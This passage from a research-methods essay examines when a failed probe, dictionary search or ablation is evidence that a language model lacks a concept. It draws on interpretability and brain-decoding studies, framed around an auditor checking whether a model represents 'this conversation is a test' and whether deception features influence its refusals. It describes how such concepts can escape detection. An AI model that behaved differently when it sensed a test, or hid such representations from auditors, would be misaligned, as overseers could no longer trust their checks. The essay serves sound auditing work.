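To test for both problems, Minder and colleagues multiplied each chat-only entry's contribution, f·d_chat, by a constant β and chose the β that best fitted the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model, then divided the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the base model's activations contain almost none of the entry's direction, and a ratio near 1 means the two models contain it equally. They computed separate ratios for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it failed to rebuild. A high ratio in the rebuilt part is a sign of decoupling, and a high ratio in the remainder is a sign of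 shrinkage.

Most of the 3,176 entries failed the test, which required a ratio below 0.5 for the rebuilt part and below 0.2 for the remainder. The base model evidently already contained many of the supposedly new concepts. Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries across a batch of inputs and has no L1 penalty. With this method, storing a shared concept twice uses two of the limited places. The second crosscoder produced fewer chat-only entries, but most of them passed the test.

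Minder and colleagues also tested whether the entries affected the chat model's behaviour. They added sets of entries to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the selected entries that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked most chat-specific did no better than the other half. When they ranked the L1 entries by the new ratios instead, the top half did nearly as well as the best BatchTopK entries.

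Minder and colleagues found similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained by reinforcement learning, though only in the middle layers of fairly small models. Passing their test doesn't prove that an entry's concept is new. They can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing one that has become active on different inputs. The test also checks the base model only for the chat model's direction, so it could miss the same concept stored along another direction.

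### Reporting a failed dictionary search

An auditor could use a positive control modeled on the London boroughs. She lists, say, 20 concepts that the model evidently uses and that are about as broad and as common in the dictionary's training data as signs of a test, then runs the same search for each. If she finds 12, her sensitivity is about 60%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, failing to find "this conversation is a test" then lowers her belief that the concept is present in the model from 30% to about 15%. With only 20 concepts, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put her belief between 22% and 8%.

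She should search by activation as well as by label, and fit a small probe to groups of entries in case training has split or absorbed the concept. She should also repeat the search in a dictionary trained with another seed, while counting the two results as partly the same evidence. Her report might say:

We searched two dictionaries for layer 16, each with about 100,000 live entries. We trained both on conversations, about one in 1,000 of which was a safety test. No single entry distinguished tests from ordinary conversations, and neither did a probe on the 16 most relevant entries. The same search found 12 of 20 comparable concepts. The dictionaries left 25% of the variance in activations unexplained, and we did not search that part.

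If a linear probe on the raw activations finds the concept, the failed dictionary search is no longer evidence that the model lacks it. The auditor should then report the failed search as a gap in the dictionary, as Kissane and colleagues did when the Pile dictionary failed to capture the refusal direction.

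## Showing that a computation is not carried out

Probes, trained readers and dictionaries test whether a concept can be read from a model's activations. The developer in the invented audit might instead claim that even if the activations reveal that a conversation is a test, nothing the model writes depends on that information. To check this, the auditor has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

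### A sum that can be read but has no effect

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes a small network that takes three digits, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the second unit's value, and the other two units have no effect on it.

| Input | Unit for i + j | Unit for i + j + k | Unit for k | Output |
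| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| (7, 8, 9) | 15 | 24 | 9 | 24 |
| (1, 2, 3), with the i + j unit copied from (7, 8, 9) | 15 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The output doesn't depend on the i + j unit, even though a probe can read i + j perfectly from it. If the network used that unit to add the first two digits and then added the third to the result, the swap in the last row would have changed the output to 15 + 3 = 18, but the output stayed at 6.

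But the network does compute i + j. An intervention that changes nothing can support the claim that a model doesn't use a computation, but not that the model doesn't carry it out. To show that a computation isn't carried out, a researcher has to examine the mechanism, which is easy for this network. For example, the network never computes i + k, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the hidden units identical values, although i + k is 4 for the first and 5 for the second. Nobody can yet examine a whole language model this way, so interventions mostly provide evidence about use.

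Even a claim that a network doesn't use a concept can be ambiguous. Suppose the digits are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Erasing all linear information about i + j from the whole layer, as LEACE would, replaces i + j with its average, 9, in every unit. The output for (1, 2, 3) then changes from 6 to 12, so the output depends on information about i + j, but the network doesn't get that information from the unit that computes only i + j. A developer who says that a model doesn't use a concept needs to specify whether the claim is about a particular component or all the information in a layer.

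### Ablation, patching and amnesic probing

In an ablation, a researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated input, and measures how much the model's performance drops. Activation patching is the swap in the table, where the researcher chooses the second input so that their hypothesis predicts a particular new output after the swap. Ablation tests whether a component matters, while patching can also test what information it carries.

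Amnesic probing removes a property from a layer instead of removing a component. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT in four steps:

1. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from activations.
2. They projected the activations so that the directions used by the classifier disappeared.
3. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
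4. They let the model continue from the edited activations and measured how well it predicted words.

Any edit might damage the model, so one control removed the same number of random directions. Another control gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the labelled property is enough to explain the damage.

The table gives accuracies in percent for BERT's last layer, when the word to be predicted was visible in the input:

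| Property | Probe | Most common label | Words, before | Words, property removed | Words, random directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe could detect where phrases start, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy didn't correlate with the effect of removal, though six is too few to rule out a correlation.

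Newer models also contain information that a probe can read but that has little effect on the next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) studied a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B using attribution graphs, which trace how sparse features influence a chosen number. It built one graph for the probe's score and another for the model's next token. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average probe score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the token's graph changed the token every time but left the probe score at 102.

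This separation is partly a product of the method, because Palit and colleagues selected features in the probe's graph that were missing from the token's graph. Removing the features shared by both graphs changed the token in 38% of prompts. The experiment also measured only the next token, but a model could use its judgement about toxicity later in a reply.

Amnesic probing can't help an auditor whose probe has failed, because it removes the directions that a successful probe finds. Elazar and colleagues state that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. The XOR example shows that this claim is too strong for a linear probe on a middle layer. The auditor whose probe got 51 out of 100 right could instead patch activations from test conversations into ordinary ones and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

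### Why an intervention may change nothing

Removing a concept may have no effect because the test inputs don't require it. With the word visible, BERT could get 94% right largely by repeating what it had been given. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases start from the last layer lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The information mattered most in layers 5 and 7, though the effect was still small. The original null result therefore shows only that BERT's last layer doesn't need this information to repeat a visible word.

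The edit may also fail to remove the concept. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, again with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers evidently recovered most of the property from what was left. In Llama-3.2-1B, Palit and colleagues removed the features specific to a truthfulness probe, and neither the probe's score nor the next token changed. Since the edit didn't affect the probe, the unchanged token is no evidence that the model ignores truthfulness.

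*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) had a less obvious version of this problem. Lovering and Pavlick borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check each part of a program against a specification. Their tests used five image models and 18 classes of picture with invented names. A "dax", for instance, consists of smooth-edged ovals in a horizontal layout.

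In one test, researchers removed the information about layout from the models' final activations. Probes then mostly failed to detect layout but could still detect shape and edge type, so the removal seemed to have worked. The researchers next had a classifier name the class from the edited activations. If the classifier relied on the removed information, its accuracy on layout should have fallen to chance, which was one third. It stayed far above that for all five models.

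The classifier may have relied on a separate representation of the whole combination, "dax", rather than on its parts, or the removal may have been incomplete. Lovering and Pavlick say they can't tell whether the representation or the ablation is at fault. For their main results, they used a single round of the projection method, while Elazar and colleagues needed 18 rounds to remove information about phrase starts from BERT's last layer. But when Lovering and Pavlick used more rounds, they damaged every concept, including those they wanted to preserve.

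They also compared individual mistakes. If a classifier builds the class name from shape, layout and edge type, it should misclassify a picture whenever a probe at the same layer misreads one of these. In most models, the two sets of mistakes overlapped little before the last layer. They consider this inconclusive too, because if the probe and the classifier both lack the necessary information, they will guess differently.

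### When other components compensate

An intervention can remove exactly what the researcher intended and still have little effect, because the rest of the network responds to the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model one at a time while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred answer and how far that score fell when they ablated the layer.

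The researchers expected that ablating a layer would lower the preferred answer's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and some late layers that normally lower the score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 2 points to the score lowers it by only 0.6. The developers had trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

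A researcher can prevent compensation by holding every later component at its original output during the ablation. The score then falls by the full 2 points. But this also blocks any influence that passes through later components, and McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost all their influence that way. The auditor should therefore measure the effect both with and without holding later components fixed. McGrath and colleagues also warn that networks may compensate best for the loss of their more important components, so a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

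These problems all lower the sensitivity of an intervention. Suppose the model does use the concept "this conversation is a test". There is a 60% chance that the auditor's conversations require it, a 70% chance that her edit removes it, and an 80% chance that she can still detect the effect after compensation. If these are independent, her sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34. If she was 30% confident beforehand that the model uses the concept, and her false-alarm rate is 5%, a null result lowers her confidence only to 23%.

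She can improve these chances, or at least measure them, by fitting new linear and nonlinear probes after the edit to see whether the concept is still readable. She can also make the same kind of edit to a concept that the model evidently uses, as a positive control.

### Whether language models plan ahead

A language model might compute something at one token that becomes useful only several tokens later. Wu, Morris and Levine call this pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). They contrast it with the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, which holds that the features most useful for predicting the next token also happen to help with later ones.

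They tested this by changing how models are trained. In ordinary training, an error at token 50 also adjusts what the model computes at token 20. Their "myopic" training removes this effect, so it doesn't reward computing information early for use at later tokens (pre-caching). If pre-caching matters, myopic models should predict text less well.

The method was tested on a task designed to call for pre-caching. The model receives a series of random numbers x and sometimes has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can do this well if it computes sin(10x) as each number arrives, before the result is needed. Ordinary training produced models that did this, and a linear probe could read sin(10x) after the first layer. When 30% of the outputs required the sum, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. A model that always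 answered zero would have had a loss of 1.26.

The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on passages of up to 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as size increased.

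In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence of planning in a much more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it wrote rhyming couplets, it represented possible rhyme words at the line break, before writing the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word, the model ended the line differently.

The two findings don't conflict. Wu and colleagues measured how much small models lose on average when training gives them no reason to plan, while Anthropic's researchers intervened on one trained model during a task where planning is useful. Rare planning barely affects an average. If preparing a rhyme lowered the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000, it would add only 0.0002 to the gap. Wu and colleagues also state that a small gap means a model could do about as well without pre-caching, but gives little information about what any specific model does.

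The planned rhymes need not be pre-caching either. Choosing a rhyme probably helps a model guess the first word of the line, so the rhyme word might be useful immediately and count as a breadcrumb. The GPT-2 result does not show that language models in general don't plan, because that claim covers other models, other tasks and a broader idea of planning than Wu and colleagues tested.

### Neurons that respond to a missing concept

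Some neurons become more active when a concept is missing from the input. This implies that the model can detect the concept, so the concept is not missing from the model itself.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron computes c − l, where c measures how strongly a photo shows Border Collie features and l does the same for the Leonberger, another dog breed. A clear photo of a Border Collie might give 1 − 0 = 1, and adding a Leonberger's muzzle would reduce this to 0. The neuron can do this only because the network detects Leonberger features.

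Standard attribution methods score each part of an input by its contribution to the output. They can't show that the absence of a Leonberger muzzle mattered when a network classifies a photo of a Border Collie, because the photo has no such muzzle to score. Hesse and colleagues instead compute the attribution for "Border Collie" on photos of other things, so the muzzle in a photo of a Leonberger gets a negative score. They also search for the image patches that activate a neuron least.

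One experiment tested whether the patches that least activate a neuron can suppress it. It used the 100 images that most activated each neuron in an image classifier's final layer before the output, with a small patch pasted into a corner of each image. In VGG19, an older classifier, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with one of the least activating patches. The pattern was similar in ResNet-50 and weaker in a vision transformer.

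Overlooking these neurons can lead to a false claim of absence. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photos of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared beside a colourful patch. They used a standard method to stop the classifier from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It still treated a missing patch as evidence of cancer, and correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions when a patch was present. Suppressing both effects raised this to 43%. A developer who checked only the first effect might have concluded that the classifier no longer relied on the patches.

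Ablation can miss the same kind of dependence. In a photo of a Border Collie, l is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing, even though the neuron relies on it being low. Copying in the value of l from a photo of a Leonberger reveals the dependence. Hesse and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but a language model might similarly recognise tests partly by their lack of typing errors. A feature for typing errors would then already be inactive in test conversations, so ablating it would have no effect. The auditor would have to patch in the feature's activations from ordinary conversations with typing errors and see whether the model stops treating the conversation as a test.

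## What null results in brain decoding have taught

Neuroscientists fit similar classifiers to recordings of brains. Several times they have failed to decode something from a brain region and later found it there with a better instrument or a different analysis.

The main method in brain decoding is multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA). A researcher might show a volunteer two striped patterns, tilted differently, while recording their brain with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Each recording is a list of numbers, one for each small block of tissue, or voxel. The researcher chooses a region, treats its voxels as coordinates and fits a classifier to them, usually a linear one, much as an auditor fits a linear probe to activations. Older methods averaged all the voxels in a region, which hides differences in the pattern across them.

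### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise the "decoder's dictum", which holds that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. The usual defence is that neurons plausibly take weighted sums of each other's signals, so the rest of the brain can extract whatever a linear classifier can.

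Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy, meaning that they use any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, researchers can decode the orientation of a striped pattern from V1, the primary visual cortex, whose neurons are well known to respond to orientation. But in humans those neurons sit in columns only about 2 mm wide, narrower than a typical voxel, so each voxel should contain neurons that prefer different orientations. The classifier may be using slight imbalances in that mixture, a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the picture. Even in V1, which certainly represents orientation, nobody knows whether the classifier is reading that representation.

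Failure to decode can also depend on such accidents. Seymour, Clifford and colleagues (2009), in *The Coding of Color, Motion, and Their Conjunction*, showed volunteers red or green dots rotating clockwise or counterclockwise. Ritchie and colleagues report that the direction of motion was classified with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Accuracy was probably higher in V1 because it responds more strongly to some directions than to others, a bias that fMRI can detect and that V5/MT+ lacks.

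The 65% accuracy in V5/MT+ is above the 50% expected from guessing, but a smaller experiment could easily have produced a null result. Suppose a researcher tests each classifier on 40 recordings and reports motion if it gets at least 26 right, which guessing would do 4% of the time. At these accuracies, she would find motion in V1 almost every time but in V5/MT+ only 57% of the time. The other 43% of the time, she might conclude that the brain's motion area doesn't represent motion. In *Single-Trial fMRI Decoding of 3D Motion with Stereoscopic and Perspective Cues*, however, Wen, Thompson and colleagues (2025) reliably decoded whether an object was moving towards or away from the viewer, from V1 and from three parts of the motion complex.

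Neuroscientists face the same trade-off as auditors when they choose between linear and nonlinear classifiers. Many avoid nonlinear classifiers because these can extract information that the brain couldn't use. But *What Makes a Pattern?* (Kragel, Carter and Huettel, 2012) shows through simulations that nonlinear classifiers can extract distinct information about interactions within a small region.

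de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace both kinds of error to the same confusion. Neuroscientists tend to ask what an experimenter can read from a region, when they should ask what the rest of the brain can read from it. A current in a wire might keep one heater switched on, while another heater changes state each time a pulse arrives, so measuring the current alone doesn't reveal what it tells the heater. They cite a study that decoded the spatial layout of scenes from the parahippocampal place area but could not decode what kind of scene it was. The study's authors concluded that the area represents layout and not meaning. de-Wit and colleagues object that a few specialised neurons could carry the meaning without leaving a trace that fMRI can detect.

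### Faces that the scanner could not tell apart

Dubois and colleagues (2015) could check such an objection in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System*. They analysed both fMRI data and single-neuron recordings from macaques, which have a well-studied set of face patches, areas of cortex that respond to faces. According to Discover, the monkeys saw pictures of five men.

In every patch, Dubois and colleagues could decode from the fMRI data which way a face was pointing, as the single-neuron recordings suggested they should. They could not decode whose face it was, even in the anterior patches, where the neurons represent identity very strongly. The contrast was clearest in a patch called AL, whose neurons encode both properties. They conclude that neurons with similar preferences for identity are only weakly clustered, so fMRI averages over neurons with different preferences.

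A rough calculation shows how much the arrangement of neurons can matter. de-Wit and colleagues report an estimate of about 40,000 neurons in a typical V1 voxel. Suppose that each neuron fires ten times a second for one of two faces and five times for the other, and that which face it prefers is random. The voxel's total is then about 300,000 spikes a second for either face, and the two totals typically differ by about 1,000, or 0.3%. If 55% of the neurons preferred the same face, the totals would differ by 20,000, or nearly 7%, even though each neuron would be just as informative as before.

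A voxel can carry almost no information about a face even when the neurons inside it carry plenty, because the scanner merges their signals. By the data processing inequality, no classifier can recover information that the recording has lost. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* (2015) reports detecting identity with fMRI in humans, though with famous faces and in a different brain area, so the null result does not show that fMRI can never do this.

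### Memories that seemed to go silent

Working memory keeps information available for a few seconds after it leaves view. In the traditional account, neurons hold the information by firing throughout that time. But when people remembered two items, experimenters could decode only the one being attended to. People could still use the other item when asked, so the brain had kept it, even though the recordings seemed to show no activity that carried it.

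*‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* offers the explanation that brief changes in the connections between neurons could hold the memory without continuing activity. The response to a neutral stimulus would then depend on the memory, and so could reveal it.

Wolff, Ding and colleagues tested this in *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography* (2015), recording from 24 people with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Each person completed 1,600 trials, and in each trial remembered the tilt of one striped pattern. In half the trials, a high-contrast bull's-eye that participants were told to ignore appeared about 1.2 seconds into the delay. To decode the tilt, Wolff and colleagues compared each trial's voltages at 17 electrodes with the average voltages for similar tilts and for tilts at right angles. Decoding worked while the pattern was visible,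 fell nearly to baseline during the delay and returned after the bull's-eye. By their estimate, people guessed on only about 7% of trials, so the memory had survived the period when it could barely be decoded.

Later experiments used two items. In 2016, Rose and colleagues restored decoding of an unattended item with a single magnetic pulse to the brain, and in 2017 Wolff's group did the same with a flash. The flash did not restore items that participants no longer needed. In many reviews and models, researchers treated these results as leading evidence for activity-silent storage.

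Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, reanalysed the 2017 data using alpha power instead of raw voltage. Alpha power is the strength of the brain's rhythmic activity at roughly ten cycles a second. They could now decode unattended items throughout the delay, before any flash, but still could not decode discarded items.

They also reanalyzed the voltage data to check whether the original null result came from low statistical power. They smoothed the voltages, averaged the decoding over the 200 milliseconds before the flash and pooled all the trials. This gave p = 0.06 for unattended items, just short of the usual threshold, and p = 0.48 for discarded items. They then split the recording sessions by how well decoding worked early in the delay. In the better sessions, they could decode unattended items during the rest of the delay (p = 0.002)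 and just before the flash (p = 0.039). The flash improved decoding only in those sessions, where a signal was already detectable.

Barbosa and colleagues made several analytic choices after others had published the data, and a p-value of 0.06 is weak evidence. But a procedure that manufactured signals should also have produced some for the discarded items, and theirs did not. The alpha-power result alone shows that failing to decode information from voltage did not mean it was absent from the activity.

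The flash could have improved decoding without reviving the memory. Suppose two remembered tilts produce average signals 1 unit apart, with a standard deviation of 4 across trials. The best cutoff identifies the tilt correctly 55% of the time. If the flash halves the standard deviation, accuracy rises to 60%, although the signal is the same size. Barbosa and colleagues found that the flash made the voltage vary less from trial to trial. But in their simulation of silent storage, reactivation made activity vary more, because the memory returned on only some trials.

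The magnetic pulse increased variation, as the silent model predicts. It also affects people's memory performance, which flashes do not. Barbosa and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that pulses reactivate silent memories, but they warn that small shifts in the coil's position could also increase variation.

More recent results have not settled the matter. In *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory*, Muhle-Karbe, Myers and Stokes (2021) recorded brain activity from 50 people who held two items in memory and switched between them. They distinguish the active state of the item selected for the next decision from the state of the item kept for later. In *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states*, Kandemir, Wilhelm and colleagues (2024) preregistered an experiment in which 30 people saw two colours and then a cue indicating which one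 they would need. Both colours could be decoded from alpha power soon after the cue, but only the needed one could be decoded later in the delay. Showing a white disc then made both colours decodable from the voltage.

The unneeded colour also biased people's answers, so the brain had kept some trace of it. This contradicts the earlier finding that a flash can't recover discarded items, and it gives some support to storage without detectable activity. But the evidence for a quiet period is again a failure to decode, this time from alpha power, and a weak signal might have gone undetected in 30 people. The title's term "activity-quiescent" is sensibly more cautious than "silent".

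### A decoding null in a test of two theories of consciousness

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues made much more explicit use of failed decoding in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly in the posterior cortex, at the back, and links it to a network's ability to influence itself.

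Neutral researchers and supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the design, the predictions and how to interpret failures. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. They used a third of it to refine their methods and the rest for the final tests.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, shown from the front, left or right. Ferrante and colleagues recorded 120 of them with fMRI, 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, and 34 with electrodes inside the skull. To pass, workspace theory needed both the category and the orientation of a stimulus to be decodable from prefrontal cortex. Category passed: the internal electrodes there distinguished faces from objects with about 70% accuracy. Orientation, which participants could see but never needed for their task, was harder to find. The table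 shows how accurately classifiers identified which way a face was pointing, where guessing would give 33%:

| Recording method | Posterior areas | Prefrontal areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal electrodes | about 95% | not above chance |
| MEG | about 75% | 35% |
| fMRI | about 45% | not above chance |

For the internal electrodes, Ferrante and colleagues computed Bayes factors between 5.11 and 8.65 in favour of no prefrontal decoding, meaning that the data were about five to nine times as probable if there was no signal to decode as if there was one. Someone who was 30% confident of finding the signal should now be 5% to 8% confident, but a supporter of workspace theory who started at 90% should still be 51% to 64% confident. In the fMRI data, between 34% and 55% of prefrontal voxels supported absence, 1% to 9% supported presence, and the rest were inconclusive. The MEG score of 35% was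 above chance, but the signal may have leaked from posterior areas.

These Bayes factors are about what the electrodes could pick up. The 576 prefrontal electrodes, spread over 29 patients, each respond to many neurons at once. If prefrontal neurons that encode face orientation are as thoroughly mixed as the macaque neurons that encode identity, the electrodes could miss them. The 70% accuracy for faces and objects is a useful positive control, but such a coarse distinction is probably easier to detect than the angle of a face. The classifiers also failed to find the orientation of objects in posterior areas. Since participants could plainly see which way the objects faced, it is hard to believe that their visual cortex lacked the information.

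Ferrante and colleagues tested another prediction with a better control. According to workspace theory, prefrontal cortex should respond briefly when a stimulus appears and again when it disappears, with silent storage in between. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes fitted this pattern. The same analysis found it in 10 electrodes elsewhere, mostly in visual areas, so the method could detect it. But a looser exploratory analysis found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both times, though earlier than the theory predicted.

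In the same experiment, adding prefrontal electrodes to posterior ones did not help a decoder distinguish faces from objects, with a Bayes factor of about 19,000 in favour of no improvement. Yet a decoder using only the prefrontal electrodes could make the same distinction, so their information was redundant with that from the posterior electrodes. Similarly, if adding layer 20 to a probe on layer 16 doesn't improve it, an auditor can't conclude that layer 20 lacks the concept.

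Defenders of workspace theory can accept these numbers and keep its central idea. Ferrante and colleagues point out that they tested the theory's claim about where the workspace is in the brain, which its supporters could revise while keeping the computational account. Defenders can also argue that the recordings were too coarse. That reply is reasonable for face orientation, but it weakens the theory somewhat because its supporters had approved the test beforehand. Ferrante and colleagues conclude that limited prefrontal representation of some conscious content challenges the theory, which is more careful than claiming the content is absent.

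### Nothing in the group, something in the individual

Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, scanned 50 people while they judged whether a cloud of dots contained more red or blue. Each analysis used about 700 trials per person. For each of 200 brain regions, Nakuci and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person, predicting reaction time and confidence from the region's average activity. They then compared two questions:

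| Regions where decoding worked | Reaction time | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On average across the group | 12% | 3.5% |
| In at least one person | 90% | 72.5% |

It is much easier to get a yes to the second question, because each region has 50 chances. Nakuci and colleagues corrected for this, but about 5% of regions would still pass by luck. With a far stricter correction for all 10,000 combinations of person and region, reaction time could be decoded from 50.5% of regions in at least one person. A second experiment with 36 people gave similar results.

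On average, a region predicted reaction time in only 6.6% of people, or about three of the 50. The group average was therefore close to zero in most regions, even where the signal in a few people was solid. In many regions, higher activity went with slower responses in some people and faster ones in others. These opposite effects would make a single model fitted to everyone fail, but they didn't cause the null results here, because each person had their own model.

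### What applies to artificial networks

A researcher studying a language model can record every unit's activations, and rerunning the model on the same input gives the same values apart from rounding. She therefore doesn't face the macaque problem, in which the instrument merges signals from neurons with opposite preferences. But she can recreate that problem by averaging activations over many tokens or compressing them before fitting a probe.

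An auditor who can record a network's activations exactly still needs statistical power. A neuroscientist can repeat a stimulus to average out recording noise, but an auditor gains nothing by repeating a conversation. Differences in topic, style and length between conversations obscure her signal, so she needs to sample more conversations.

An ordinary transformer has no direct counterpart to storage in changing connections, because its weights stay fixed during a conversation and whatever it carries forward from earlier text is in its activations. But a concept can still seem to disappear. At token 200 the model might compute that the conversation is a test, and a probe at token 900 might find no sign of this, even though attention retrieves the information when a later question calls for it. The auditor can borrow the sonar idea by adding a neutral sentence and probing again. Unlike the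 neuroscientists, she can then check every earlier token to find where the information was.

She can also learn more than a neuroscientist can about how the rest of the system uses a signal. Neuroscientists seldom know what one brain area takes from another, but a network's weights specify exactly how each layer processes its input. She can also test what the model uses with the interventions described earlier, though they have problems.

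The lesson about individuals also applies to families of models. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and a probe's average accuracy across them is near chance, the concept may still be readable in one of them. The developer should fit a new probe to each version, since a direction that works in one may point the wrong way in another, and report each result separately.

Neuroscientists have more independent evidence for judging a null result than auditors of language models do. They distrusted the weak motion signal in V5/MT+ because earlier work had shown what the area does, and they could check a failed scan of the face patches against recordings from single neurons. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what each part of a large language model does. When a probe finds nothing at layer 16, the auditor usually has no independent reason to doubt the result, so she has to test the probe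 with a positive control.

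## What a complete decomposition would allow one to rule out

An auditor with a full account of how a network works could rule out a concept or computation by checking that no part of the network represents or performs it. She would not need to estimate the sensitivity of her search. This is a large part of the appeal of mechanistic decomposition for safety work.

### The argument by exhaustion

The argument has four premises, and each depends on something a researcher could get wrong:

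| Premise | What it takes for granted |
| --- | --- |
| The parts together do exactly what the network does | This is true of every input the claim covers, including inputs nobody has tried |
| The description of each part is correct | The part does nothing else on unusual inputs |
| No single part implements the concept | Somebody has said what would count as implementing it |
| No combination of parts implements it | The researcher can check the combinations, including those that span several layers |

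If all four premises are true, the concept is absent. Researchers can come close to this standard for a very small network.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has released a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes one with 10 parameters, trained to pick the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The network computes a score for each position, and its answer depends on the difference between the two scores. Because of the network's simple design, this difference has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ in each of six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane.

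ARC worked out from the weights how a₀ and a₁ compare in every region. In four regions the network's answer is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network makes mistakes only when its two inputs are almost equal. The calculated error rate, about 1 in 13,000, is very close to the measured one.

This rules out a hidden trigger. It proves, without testing any pairs, that the network never picks the wrong one of two clearly different numbers, such as 1.7 and −0.3. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible.

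### Enumerative safety

The most ambitious version of this idea is enumerative safety, the hope of checking a complete list of a model's features for dangerous ones. *Interpretability* (Olah, 2021) had asked for research that would let auditors catch safety problems nobody had anticipated. According to *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), a claim that a model will never lie has to cover its worst behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, whereas machine learning normally deals with average behaviour on familiar ones. A complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", and so a way to reason about all of the model's behaviour.

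Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) similarly describes mechanistic interpretability as a big, risky bet, and compares the goal to a code review that would either find unsafe aspects of a model or give strong guarantees of safety.

Olah starts from the parts because even a linear probe can compute a concept that the network hasn't computed. If an image classifier detects snouts, fur and eyes one layer before it detects dog heads, a probe on the earlier layer can combine them into a dog-head detector that the network doesn't have until the next layer. A good decomposition could show that the detector is absent from the earlier layer, even though the probe succeeds.

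A model that understands the world has to represent unpleasant things, so we can't expect it to have no feature for deception. Some researchers have therefore proposed the subtler claim that deception features take no part in certain circuits. In the invented audit, the developer might admit that the model represents "this conversation is a test" but claim that this representation never influences whether it refuses a request. Proving this would require a complete account of the connections between features as well as a list of the features.

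### Networks that researchers have taken apart

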